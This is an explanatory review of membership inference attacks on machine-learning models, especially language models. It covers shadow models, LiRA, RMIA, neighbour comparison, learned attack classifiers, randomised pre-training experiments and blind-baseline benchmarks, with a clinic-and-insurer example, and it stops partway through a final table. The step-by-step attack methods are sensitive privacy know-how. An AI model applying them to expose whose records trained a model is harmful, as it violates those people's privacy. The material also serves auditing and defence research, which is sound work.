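Suppose text A is a standard appointment reminder and text B is a letter full of unusual drug names. The target model's average loss (negative log-probability) per token is 2.0 on A and 3.5 on B, so an attack that uses only this loss picks A as the more likely member of the training data. A reference model trained on neither text has losses of 2.1 on A and 4.2 on B. The target's loss is lower than the reference's by only 0.1 on A but by 0.7 on B, so an attack that compares the two losses picks B.

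*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly raw loss can fail, using a classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The loss attack was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which it ranked as most likely to be members, because a low loss often meant only that the image was easy to classify. A high loss was good evidence that the model hadn't trained on an image, and the attack was right about every image in the 1% with the highest losses.

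How well the correction works depends on the reference model. If the reference model also trained on text B, B's score rises under both models and the difference shrinks. If the reference model has seen few medical letters, the target will give all the clinic's letters higher scores than the reference does, including letters the clinic never used for training.

### Shadow training

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced shadow models as a way to learn what membership looks like without knowing a single member of the target's data. They attacked classifiers, which sort records into classes and return a probability for each class. The attack has four steps:

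1. The attacker collects data resembling the target's training data and divides it into training sets and test sets.
2. The attacker trains a shadow model on each training set, using the same algorithm or commercial service as the target's owner.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its training set and its test set, and labels the outputs "in" and "out".
4. The attacker trains a second classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs, and applies it to the target's output for the candidate.

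Shokri and colleagues also tested the attack when the attacker has no real data for the first step. Google's prediction service had trained the target model on 10,000 shopping records to sort shoppers into 100 styles. Each record listed which of 600 products a person had bought.

| Source of shadow data | Precision | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Real records of other shoppers | 93.5% | 99.4% |
| Records synthesised by querying the target | 89.6% | 52.6% |
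| Records generated from how often people buy each product | 79.5% | 99.1% |

To synthesise a record, the attacker starts with random purchases and repeatedly changes a few, keeping the changes that raise the target's confidence in a chosen class. This took 156 queries per record on average, or about 4.7 million for the 30,000 records in the experiment. The method worked badly for rare classes, with precision below 10% for a few that each supplied less than 0.6% of the target's training data.

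Small errors in the shadow data mattered less. In a test on people's location histories, the attack's precision was 67.8% with real data, 66.6% with a tenth of the entries replaced by random values, and 61.3% with a fifth replaced.

These results come from conditions that favoured the attacker. Half the candidates were members, and the first row of the table implies an FPR of about 7%. At that rate, if only one candidate in a hundred were a member, precision would drop from 93.5% to about 13%. The shopping model had also overfitted heavily, classifying 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 66% of new ones. When Shokri and colleagues used two shopping styles, the model classified 98% of new records correctly and the attack's precision was 50.5%, about the same as guessing.

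Later attacks got good results with far fewer shadow models and no separate attack model, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). This suggests that most of the signal is a simple statistical difference between outputs for members and non-members.

### LiRA: two distributions and a ratio

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues estimates that difference separately for each candidate. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the candidate included and half without. Each shadow model gives the candidate a score. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the candidate and another to the scores from models trained without it, and then computes

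ratio = density of the target's score under the "with" curve / density under the "without" curve

A high ratio is evidence of membership. For classifiers, the score is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class, because neither p nor the loss follows a bell curve.

Suppose the cardiologist's letter has normally distributed losses, averaging 1.20 under the models trained with it and 1.40 under the others, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. If its loss under the clinic's assistant is 1.22, the likelihood ratio is about 5, so this loss is about five times as likely if the clinic used the letter. A different letter might average 0.45 under the models trained with it and 0.50 under the others. For that letter, a loss of 0.50 would be weak evidence against membership, even though it is much lower than 1.22.

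This is the online version, and it requires new models for each batch of candidates. The offline version uses only models trained without the candidate, so the attacker can train them in advance. The attacker then estimates how often a non-member would have a loss as low as the candidate's. In the example, a loss of 1.22 or less would occur about 3.6% of the time, so the attacker would flag the letter at an FPR of 5% but not at 1%.

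Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA mostly on images, but also on a small GPT-2 model that they trained for 20 epochs on about half a million Wikipedia sentences. With 256 shadow models, LiRA identified 1.4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, while an attack using only the raw loss identified 0.1%, no better than chance. A simpler attack, which subtracts the average score under models trained without the text, identified 1.1%. So for these sentences, most of the gain came from having reference models, and fitting two curves added little. The curves and other refinements mattered much more on CIFAR-10, where LiRA identified 8.4% of members and the simpler attack identified 1.3%.

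The attacker's data doesn't have to overlap with the target's. In an image experiment, LiRA did equally well when the shadow models were trained on entirely separate pictures from the same source. Pictures from another source lowered the TPR at low FPRs but raised the AUC from about 0.68 to 0.78, a rise that Carlini and colleagues don't explain. Adding shadow models improved the attack up to about 64, with diminishing returns after that. Each of their CIFAR models took six minutes to train, so 64 take about six hours. An attacker may be unable to train even one shadow model for a large language model.

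### RMIA: fewer models, more comparison texts

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, make up for a shortage of reference models with known non-members. Their attack, RMIA, first computes how much more probable the candidate x is under the target than under the references:

r(x) = probability of x under the target / average probability of x under the reference models

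It then computes the same ratio for many non-members drawn from the general population. In the simplest setting, the candidate's score is the share of these comparison texts whose ratio is no higher than its own. If the letter's ratio is at least as high as those of 990 out of 1,000 comparison texts, its score is 0.99. Flagging every candidate that scores at least 0.99 gives an FPR of about 1% if the comparison texts resemble the non-members among the candidates.

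An unbiased average would need references trained with the candidate as well as without it. The offline version of RMIA avoids this by scaling up the average from models trained without it, since training on a text usually makes the text more probable. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report these AUCs on CIFAR-10:

| Reference models | RMIA, offline | LiRA, offline | LiRA, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.686 | 0.532 | not possible |
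| 2 | 0.701 | 0.544 | 0.640 |
| 4 | 0.710 | 0.546 | 0.670 |
| 127 (254 for online) | 0.717 | 0.552 | 0.720 |

RMIA with one reference model gets close to the AUC that LiRA reaches with 254. More reference models still help when false alarms must be rare. At an FPR of 0.01%, RMIA's TPR rose from 1.2% with one model to 4.2% with 127. More comparison examples also help. In a version with 254 reference models, the AUC rose from 0.587 with 25 comparison images to 0.683 with 2,500.

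The offline comparison may be unfair to LiRA. Carlini and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.674 for offline LiRA on CIFAR-10, and Zarifzadeh and colleagues say they got much weaker results with the original code. They also tested only classifiers of images and shopping records, so the table doesn't show how RMIA would perform on a language model.

If attackers generate their own candidates, most will look unlike the training data. In a relevant test, where the non-members came from a different image collection, offline LiRA did little better than guessing, and RMIA's AUC was at least 21% higher than that of the strongest earlier offline attack.

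### Doing without similar data

*Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (Mattern, Mireshghallah et al., 2023) replaces the reference model with reference texts. A second language model, BERT, generates 100 "neighbours" of the candidate, each with one word changed to another that fits. The attacker subtracts the target's average loss on the neighbours from its loss on the candidate. If the target assigns a much higher probability to "the patient reported mild chest pain" than to "the patient reported slight chest pain" and 99 similar variants, it may have trained on that exact sentence.

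They compared this with several references for a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned. The figures are TPRs at an FPR of 1%.

| The attacker compares the candidate's loss with | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (raw loss) | 3.5% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| its loss under the base model | 4.2% | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| its loss under a model tuned on related data | 4.8–4.9% | 6.5–6.6% | not tested |
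| the target's loss on neighbours | 8.3% | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| its loss under a model tuned on the same kind of data | 18.9% | 13.9% | 11.7% |

The last row assumes an ideal case, in which the attacker has as many texts as the target's owner, drawn from the same collection. For news, replacing those texts with news summaries from other categories or another site reduced the number of members identified by about three quarters. The neighbour attack recovered some of that loss. Mattern and colleagues call it competitive with the ideal reference, which is true only at a false positive rate of 0.01%, where both identify less than 0.3% of members on all three datasets. At a rate of 1%, the ideal reference identifies about two to five times as many members as the neighbour attack.

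The neighbour attack needs no data beyond the candidate text, but it does need access to probabilities and about a hundred extra queries. With five neighbours instead of 100, the TPR on news fell to 3.0%, below that of raw loss. The attack also relies on the neighbours being as natural as the original. Any model gives "Yours sincerely" a far higher probability than "Yours honestly", so the attack may wrongly classify a letter full of stock phrases as a member.

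In *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023) get the similar data from the target itself. The attacker gives the target short pieces of public text, collects what it writes next, and fine-tunes the base model on that output to make a reference model. An assistant tuned on cardiology letters will tend to write cardiology letters, so the insurer doesn't need its own collection. The attack also compares the candidate with paraphrases, much as the neighbour attack does.

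Across four language models and three datasets, this combination averaged an AUC of 0.92 and a TPR of 47% at an FPR of 1%, compared with a TPR of 14% for a reference tuned on similar data. About 1,000 queries worked nearly as well as 10,000, and starting from unrelated public text lowered performance by at most 3.6%. The attacker needs token probabilities and a way to fine-tune the same base model. The attack may be weaker on the most exposed texts. If the target reproduces a memorised letter while generating the reference data, the reference learns that letter too, and the difference between the models shrinks.

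The ranking of these attacks varies between studies. Both teams fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on the AG News collection. Mattern and colleagues found that neighbours worked better than the base model as a reference (8.3% versus 4.2%), while Fu and colleagues found that they worked worse (3.6% versus 9.2%). Mattern and colleagues warn that results depend on how the target was trained and how much it overfits.

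### A classifier that attackers can reuse

*Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2026) returns to shadow training but does it only once. Anyone who fine-tunes a public model on a public dataset knows which texts are members. Ilić and colleagues did this with 10 models and 3 datasets, and trained one small classifier, LT-MIA, on all 30 combinations. For each token, the classifier receives 154 numbers describing the predictions of the fine-tuned model and its base model, including both losses and the ranks each model assigns to the other's most likely tokens. The attacker can then apply LT-MIA to a new target without further training.

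They tested it on models and datasets that it had not trained on. For seven transformers, the usual design for language models, the figures were:

| Attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.622 | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Loss compared with the base model | 0.760 | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| EZ-MIA, a hand-designed comparison with the base model | 0.887 | 23.0% | 6.1% |
| LT-MIA | 0.908 | 37.5% | 17.1% |

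LT-MIA was trained only on transformers, but it also worked on three models that are not standard transformers, with AUCs from 0.936 to 0.972. With 18,000 training examples in total, training the classifier on all 30 combinations instead of one raised its AUC on new combinations from 0.796 to 0.860. The whole project took about 30 hours on one GPU.

With LT-MIA, the insurer doesn't need cardiology letters, but it does need the matching base model and the full list of token scores from both models, which closed commercial services don't provide. Its patient login shows only text, so the insurer can't currently use the attack. LT-MIA is also weaker when the base model was already trained on the text. Its AUC fell to 0.781 for Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text, which was probably in that model's pre-training data. Ilić and colleagues tested only fine-tuning data, and it is still unknown whether a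 learned attack could detect pre-training data.

### Attackers who already hold some of the data

Most of these attackers start without any known members. *PerProb* (Liao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) compares four attackers, one of whom has part of the victim's dataset. Each trains a shadow model and uses its outputs to train an attack model. The scores below are for GPT-2 models that classify texts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR.

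| Attacker | Holds | Example for the clinic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | data like the victim's | another cardiology clinic | average F1 of 71.4% |
| 2 | data like the victim's, and the victim model's weights | the same clinic with a copy of the model | average F1 of 73.7% |
| 3 | data from another source, plus a tenth of the similar data | the insurer with general medical letters and a few from cardiology | precision about 5% lower than attacker 1 |
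| 4 | 10% to 50% of the victim's data | a former employee who kept some letters | F1 above 60% on every dataset |

Liao and colleagues count any F1 above 50% as a success. This threshold is too low because, if half the candidates are members, someone who calls every text a member has a precision of 50% and a TPR of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. An F1 of 60% would be worse than this baseline, and attackers 1 and 2 beat it only modestly. The similarity of the data seems to matter for attacker 3, who did best when attacking a news model using newsgroup posts on similar topics.

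Liao and colleagues also used perplexity and average log-probability to compare texts that the models generated. These figures are hard to interpret. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, so a perplexity of 1,150 should correspond to an average log-probability of about −7, but they report −38.8.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous attacker 4 is. Holding part of the data can help an attacker in ways that an F1 score for membership doesn't measure. The former employee knows the clinic's templates and the names of some patients, which help with extraction. The extreme case is the attacker in the reconstruction game, who holds every record but one. Liao and colleagues call attacker 4 white-box, which could mislead readers because this attacker's advantage is holding some of the data, not seeing the weights.

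### Auditors and outsiders

The clinic's own auditor can have nearly everything that these threat models give an attacker. It knows every member, has letters that the clinic left out of the tuning, and can repeat the tuning with or without any given letter. Strong assumptions require only computing time from the auditor, and they suit an audit, which should find the patients most at risk. Carlini and colleagues argue that a strong but slow attack is much more valuable than a fast but weak one, and that an attack succeeds if it reliably exposes even a few people. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on unseen data to its loss on training data. An auditor can monitor this ratio without running an attack, which takes less computation.

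The same audit could overestimate what the insurer can do by several times. In the news experiment by Mattern and colleagues, the TPR was 18.9% with ideal reference data and 4.2% with only the base model. If one in a hundred candidates were a member, 16% of flagged texts would be real members in the first case and 4% in the second. Mattern and colleagues point out that good public data may not exist in fields such as medicine, where privacy matters most. Zarifzadeh and colleagues treat online attacks, which need new models for each query, only as proofs of concept.

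But an attacker's lack of data is a fragile defence. Another clinic's archive might leak, or the former employee might talk to the insurer, and the clinic can't then recall any model weights it has published. New methods can also make the missing data unnecessary, as Fu and colleagues' self-generated references did for fine-tuned models. If an auditor reports both the 18.9% and the 4.2%, with the data each requires, the clinic can see how much of its protection depends on nobody else having similar letters.

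## Experiments that randomise the pre-training data

An attack that scores members higher than non-members may have detected training or some other difference between the two groups. If all the members are news stories from 2021 and all the non-members are from 2026, a program that looks for dates can separate them without using the model. An attack may also fail either because training left no trace or because that attack misses it.

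Researchers can rule out the first mistake by choosing at random which texts go into the training data. Random selection makes members and non-members alike on average in every respect, including those that nobody thought to measure. It corresponds to the coin flip in the membership game. Randomising pre-training data requires control of an expensive training run, so most researchers have instead used released models and inferred afterwards which texts were probably members.

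The randomisation also has to cover everything that could reveal membership. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a side experiment on scientific papers that had this problem. A coin flip decided which paper in each pair to add to a model's training data, but the added paper was always LaTeX source code and the other was always text taken from a PDF. A model trained on neither paper could tell the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.84. Scoring both papers in the same format lowered the AUC to about chance, at 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF text.

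### Thousands of models on random halves of a web collection

LiRA compares a candidate's loss with its losses under models trained with and without that candidate. Training those models had taken too much compute for LiRA to be run on pre-training at any size. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did so by training more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

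For each experiment, they fixed a pool of texts from C4, a public collection of cleaned-up web pages, and trained every model on a different random half of the pool. Each text was therefore in the training data of about half the models. To attack one model, they used 128 others as references, about 64 of which had trained on the text being tested. The largest pool held 100 million texts.

This attacker is far stronger than any outsider. It has texts from the same distribution as the target's data, knows the training recipe and can pre-train 128 models, so a lack of resources would not explain poor results.

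The main experiment made a single pass (or epoch) over the data and used 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the most out of a fixed computing budget.

| Parameters | AUC after one pass |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.68 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
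| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack did better than random guessing at every model size but never reached an AUC of 0.7. Its most confident answers were not very reliable either. Half the texts in the pool were members, and of the 1,000 texts it ranked as the most likely members for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were.

Hayes and colleagues had expected the attack to do about equally well at every size, since the training data grew in proportion to the model. The low figures at 489 million and 1 billion parameters don't show that larger models are safer. When every model trained on the same 8.3 million texts, the share of members caught rose steadily with size. Training settings probably explain part of the pattern. The AUC for the 140-million-parameter model after one pass was about 0.68 in one set-up and 0.573 in another, which Hayes and colleagues put down to variation between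 runs and very different learning rates. (The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights.)

Adding more reference models would hardly have helped, because going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. They also tried RMIA, which is designed to need few reference models. With four reference models trained on the candidate and four trained without it, RMIA reached an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. With 64 of each, RMIA reached 0.658 and LiRA 0.678.

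### Single decisions that depend on the order of the data

An attack's AUC can be stable across training runs even when its decisions about individual texts are very unstable. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same roughly 500,000 texts, changing only the random order of the data, and attacked every copy with the same references. The AUC was stable at 0.752 ± 0.007. But at an FPR of 2%, the decisions on 18.4% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, as the attack classified each of these texts as a member for about half of the copies and as a non-member for the rest.

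Hayes and colleagues conclude that such decisions are not reliable knowledge about membership. This is clearly right for negative answers, which are weak evidence if the attack misses the same text half the time. A positive answer is harder to dismiss, because the attack flags only 2% of non-members, however inconsistent it is on members. But the accused developer could fairly reply that shuffling the same data differently would have produced the opposite answer.

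### Membership without extraction

An attack can identify a text as a member even if the model is unlikely to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, gave the 140-million-parameter model the first 50 tokens of each, and computed the probability that it would continue with the correct next 50. The highest probability was 0.7%. For most of the texts, both members and non-members, the probability was below 10⁻⁴³. They found no correlation between a text's risk of being identified as a member and its risk of being reproduced.

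This doesn't establish that the risks are unrelated in general. A model this small, after one pass over its data, can reproduce almost nothing word for word, so there was hardly any extraction for the membership scores to predict. Evidence from a larger model suggests that a text needs fewer repetitions to be detectable from the loss than to be reproduced. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted texts into pre-training data a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256. With 4 copies of a Wikipedia passage, an 8-billion-parameter model already had a measurably lower loss on it than on passages left out. A test of verbatim memorisation showed a difference only from 16 copies.

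### An official training stage, run a second time

Developers train the models that people use for much longer than Hayes and colleagues could train theirs. OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), has about 1 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens. That is roughly 4,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Hayes and colleagues' models. AI2 then trained it on another 50 billion tokens in a shorter stage called mid-training, during which the learning rate falls to zero.

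AI2 published the data, the code and the seed, a number that fixes the random order of the data. Banaei and colleagues could therefore repeat all of mid-training with the same text in the same order, except for the documents they wanted to test. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all real arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. The documents in each pair came from the same source and had similar lengths and similar losses before mid-training. The researchers chose one document from each pair at random to replace some of AI2's text in the training data. The replacements occupied 0.2% of the positions in the data.

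The control was AI2's own model, trained from the same seed on the original text, so the experiment needed only one new training run. The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the chosen document was inserted once and a search for matching passages of 40 words or more found neither document in AI2's earlier training data.

Training on a document once lowered its loss, relative to the control, by 0.0221 more than it lowered its partner's, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The effect is small but consistent, since the inserted document's loss fell more than its partner's in 85.4% of the pairs.

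### Four reference regimes

To exploit such a small change, an attacker has to know what the loss would have been without it. Banaei and colleagues define four regimes by how close the attacker can get to a copy of the target that did not train on the document:

- **No reference.** The attacker has only the target's token probabilities.
- **Published checkpoint.** The attacker downloads OLMo 2 1B as it was just before mid-training. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training.)
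- **Retrained model.** The attacker repeats mid-training from the published recipe, with a different seed. Banaei and colleagues used another of AI2's own runs for this.
- **Exact counterfactual.** The attacker has the control itself, with the same seed and the same data apart from the replacements. No real outsider has this.

In the last three regimes, the attack subtracts the document's loss under the target from its loss under the reference. The last column of the table gives the number of matched pairs needed to detect that a developer used a whole collection.

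| Reference | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw loss) | 0.519 | 1.4% | not reported |
| Published checkpoint | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Retrained model | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

Raw loss and every other score that needs no reference were close to useless. Min-K% had an AUC of 0.527, and the best of the group reached 0.566. These scores mostly measure how predictable a document is, and the pairs were matched on predictability.

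The retrained model came close to the ideal because changing the seed makes little difference. On documents that neither run had trained on, the difference in loss between two AI2 runs had a standard deviation of only 0.0075, compared with 0.0309 for the differences within the test pairs. But the retrained model also used AI2's exact data. An attacker who has to reconstruct the data from a written description would do worse, and the experiment doesn't measure how much worse.

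Even the exact counterfactual identified fewer than 4% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. By Jayaraman and colleagues' formula for precision, 79% of flagged documents are members if half the candidates are members, 17% if one in 20 is, and less than 1% if one in 500 is.

Banaei and colleagues raised the TPR with the exact counterfactual from 3.8% to 8.8% by dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise, but the AUC barely changed. They devised this refinement after settling their protocol, and their tests on collections were also unplanned, so both results call for a little more caution than the plain comparison.

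### Whole subjects shift together

If the scores of members and non-members followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.767 would correspond to a TPR of about 10% at an FPR of 1%. The actual TPR was much lower, at 3.8%, partly because the experiment also changed the model's predictions for documents it had never trained on.

About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers. Compared with the control, the new model's loss on arXiv papers outside its training data (non-members) fell by 0.0421. This is nearly twice the further fall of 0.0232 on arXiv papers that were themselves inserted. Loss on non-members fell by 0.0107 for Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for StackExchange posts. Most of the highest-scoring non-members are arXiv papers, so an attacker who uses a single threshold for all sources has to set it too high to detect most Wikipedia and StackExchange members.

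An attacker who knows each document's source, and has non-members from that source, can set a separate threshold for each source. With the exact counterfactual, this raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 3.8% to 16.5%, or from 8.8% to 31.4% with the noise correction. With the retrained model the figures were 8.2% and 20.2%, and with the published checkpoint they stayed below 3%. Rates for individual sources varied widely around the average. Without the noise correction, the attack detected 52.0% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. One exposure had changed the losses of both by similar amounts, but the posts' scores varied less, so the shift was easier to detect. These rates are less certain than the pooled ones because each threshold is based on few non-members.

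An attacker can sometimes detect a single document that appeared only once in the training data. A short, formulaic text can be quite vulnerable if the attacker has a near-perfect reference and good non-members. A standard clinic letter might be closer to a StackExchange post than to a research paper in this respect, though Banaei and colleagues tested no medical text.

The experiment may also understate what a perfect reference model could do. The control differs from the target by all 7,814 inserted documents, not just the one under test, and the other insertions moved the held-out partners by widely varying amounts. A control that lacked only the one document would avoid this variation, but an outsider would be even less likely to have one, because any reference model an outsider can obtain will differ from the target in many documents.

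### One document or a whole collection

The variation between documents largely averages out when the question is whether a developer used a collection. Suppose a publisher has n pairs, each made up of one suspect document and one comparable document that the developer cannot have used. The publisher computes the difference in score within each pair and tests whether the average is above zero. If d is the mean difference divided by its standard deviation, the number of pairs required is roughly

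n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

The first number in the bracket limits false alarms to 5%, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting real use. With the exact counterfactual, d is 0.71, so n is 12.3, which rounds up to 13. With the retrained model, d is 0.68 and n is 14. With the published checkpoint, d is 0.27 and n is about 85, close to the 87 that Banaei and colleagues calculate from unrounded figures.

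Averaging over groups of documents helps just as much without pairing. With the exact counterfactual, the AUC rose from 0.767 for single documents to 0.949 for groups of 10 and 0.990 for groups of 20. With the published checkpoint, the AUC for groups of 10 was 0.771, about the same as for single documents with the exact counterfactual.

The test does not work on every set of 13 documents, however, because averaging removes random variation but not a difference that all the documents share. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 arXiv papers that had never been in the training data with StackExchange posts, which served as the known non-members. The test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials, and using more papers would only have increased the statistical confidence of the wrong result.

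A clinic that suspects a vendor of using its archive therefore needs letters that the vendor never had but that are otherwise just like the suspect ones. Such letters are hard to find afterwards. A clinic that plans ahead could randomly choose one letter from each matched pair to give the vendor and hold back the other.

### Repetition

A text that occurs several times in the training data is much easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers more than once:

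| Copies | Average extra fall in loss | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The effect on the loss grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.726 at 32 copies. The attack began to detect most members somewhere between four and eight copies. The TPRs for repeated papers are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level, so one or two non-members set the threshold. If one candidate in 500 is a member, a flagged paper with eight copies is a member only 13% of the time.

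Hayes and colleagues saw a similar rise when a model trained on its data more than once. The AUC was 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model that trained once on its full dataset, and 0.744 when the same model trained twice on half of the data, for the same total amount of training. Halving the data could account for some of the increase, but the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model also rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through an unchanged dataset.

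The effect of a given number of copies depends on the size of the training set. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts, the same number of times, into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. On nearly every task, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger set memorised less from the same number of copies. The range of four to eight copies therefore applies only to a 50-billion-token stage at the end of one model's training.

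### Early and late exposure

Wei and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models in which the inserted texts appeared during only part of pre-training. Texts inserted only in the first quarter were not measurably memorised by the end of training, while texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run. Wei and colleagues recommend that developers place sensitive data early in training. Hayes and colleagues likewise found that LiRA was better at identifying texts from late in training.

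In OLMo's mid-training, a document inserted near the start was about as detectable at the end of the stage as one inserted near the finish. Banaei and colleagues scored checkpoints along the way and found that documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates had a peak effect of 0.0843, of which 21% remained at the end. Documents inserted after update 20,000 had a peak effect of 0.0217, of which 82% remained. Both groups finished with an effect of about 0.018 because the early documents had more time to fade, but the model had also trained on them at a much higher learning rate.

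The two influences cancel only under a particular learning-rate schedule, so neither result supports a general rule about where to put private text. A developer would have to measure the effect for its own schedule.

### After post-training

Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot by post-training it on example conversations, preferences between answers, and problems with checkable solutions. Post-training is a form of adaptation, so looking for the pre-training documents afterwards corresponds to auditing pre-training after adaptation in the game with two coins.

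Banaei and colleagues put both the new model and the control through AI2's full post-training recipe. At the stage corresponding to AI2's released chatbot, 89% of the average effect on the loss remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, while the TPR at 1% FPR rose from 3.8% to 4.7%. Post-training had a larger effect on which documents were exposed than on the total exposure. The effect on a pair before post-training correlated only weakly (0.32) with the effect afterwards. The AUC for StackExchange posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while that for arXiv papers rose slightly.

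A developer therefore can't count on post-training to remove evidence of what the pre-training data contains. However, these figures assume that the attacker's reference model has gone through the same post-training, so the attacker would also need to obtain the post-training recipe.

### Larger models and undisclosed recipes

Hayes and colleagues report an AUC of 0.553 at 1 billion parameters, compared with 0.767 for OLMo 2 1B. These results are compatible because the attacker's task differed, and comparing them doesn't show which model leaks more. Hayes and colleagues varied the whole training set, so each reference model shared only about half of its data with the target. In the OLMo experiment, the control and the target had 99.8% of their data positions in common, and the test documents were added during the final stage of training.

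Each design can also measure something the other can't. Hayes and colleagues had about 64 models trained on a given text and about 64 trained without it, so they could estimate how exposed that text was and how much depended on chance. Banaei and colleagues had a single new run and saw only one outcome for each document, but they could follow real documents through a developer's official recipe and find out how later training affected the evidence.

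The largest models in both studies have about 1 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion and found that the larger model memorised more at the same number of copies, and began memorising at fewer copies. They also inserted artificial biographies. When a biography appeared 16 times in 100 billion tokens, an attacker who already knew most of it could infer the missing details from the 8-billion-parameter model with close to 100% accuracy. An attacker who knew only the person's name did far worse.

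The leading commercial models are much larger than this, which should increase memorisation, but their training sets are also larger, which should dilute it. None of the three experiments shows which effect is stronger, or what happens when the developer keeps the training recipe secret. An outsider can't retrain a model on unpublished data, and the developer may not release an earlier checkpoint. The outsider would then have to use either scores that need no reference model, which reached an AUC of at most 0.566 on the OLMo documents, or another company's model as the reference, which neither Hayes and colleagues nor Banaei and colleagues tested.

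## Tests on released models with membership guessed afterwards

An outsider who can't see a commercial model's training data or retrain the model may still be able to compute a score for a suspect text. To interpret the score, they need some texts known to be in the training data (members) and some known not to be (non-members). In the randomised experiments, researchers chose the members themselves, but for most released models, researchers have to guess which texts are members.

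### Older texts as members, newer texts as non-members

Researchers usually guess membership from dates. A text is probably a member if it was on a popular website for years before the developer collected its data. Text written after the model's cutoff date, which is the date of the latest text in the training data, should be a non-member.

In 2023, Weijia Shi and colleagues built the best-known benchmark of this kind, WikiMIA, from Wikipedia pages about events. They labelled pages from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members, so WikiMIA suits any model trained between those dates. A second benchmark, BookMIA, pairs excerpts from books that GPT-3 had memorised with excerpts from books first published in 2023 or later.

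The same team introduced Min-K%, an attack that needs probability access. Raw loss averages over every token, and most tokens are easy for any model to predict. Min-K% averages over only the k% of tokens that the model found least probable:

Min-K% score = −(1/m) × Σ log p(token | all tokens before it), over the m least probable tokens

A low score suggests membership, because a text that the model didn't train on will usually contain a few very improbable words. In a ten-token sentence with k = 20, only the two least probable tokens count. If they are a surname and a drug name with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the score is 4.3. If training on the sentence raises these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.2, the score falls to 2.0.

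Min-K% seemed to work well. Meeus and colleagues report that it had an AUC of 0.74 on WikiMIA for LLaMA-30B and 0.88 on BookMIA for GPT-3. They count at least ten further attacks tested on such benchmarks by September 2024.

### Baselines that ignore the model

Meeus and colleagues tested how well they could separate members from non-members using the texts alone, without querying any model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) did the same. If the two groups differed only in membership, such a "blind" baseline would do no better than guessing.

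Both teams trained classifiers on word counts from part of each dataset and tested them on the rest. Das and colleagues also tried cruder rules, including one that classifies a WikiMIA text as a member if the latest date it mentions is before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, this rule identified 52.3% of members, the word-count classifier identified 94.7%, and the best published attack identified 43.2%.

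The table compares AUCs. The baselines for WikiMIA and the Gutenberg books come from Meeus and colleagues, and those for the two "Temporal" datasets come from Das and colleagues. The other two rows give both teams' figures, with those from Meeus and colleagues first.

| Dataset | Non-members | Best reported attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | event pages from 2023 onwards | 0.84 | 0.99 |
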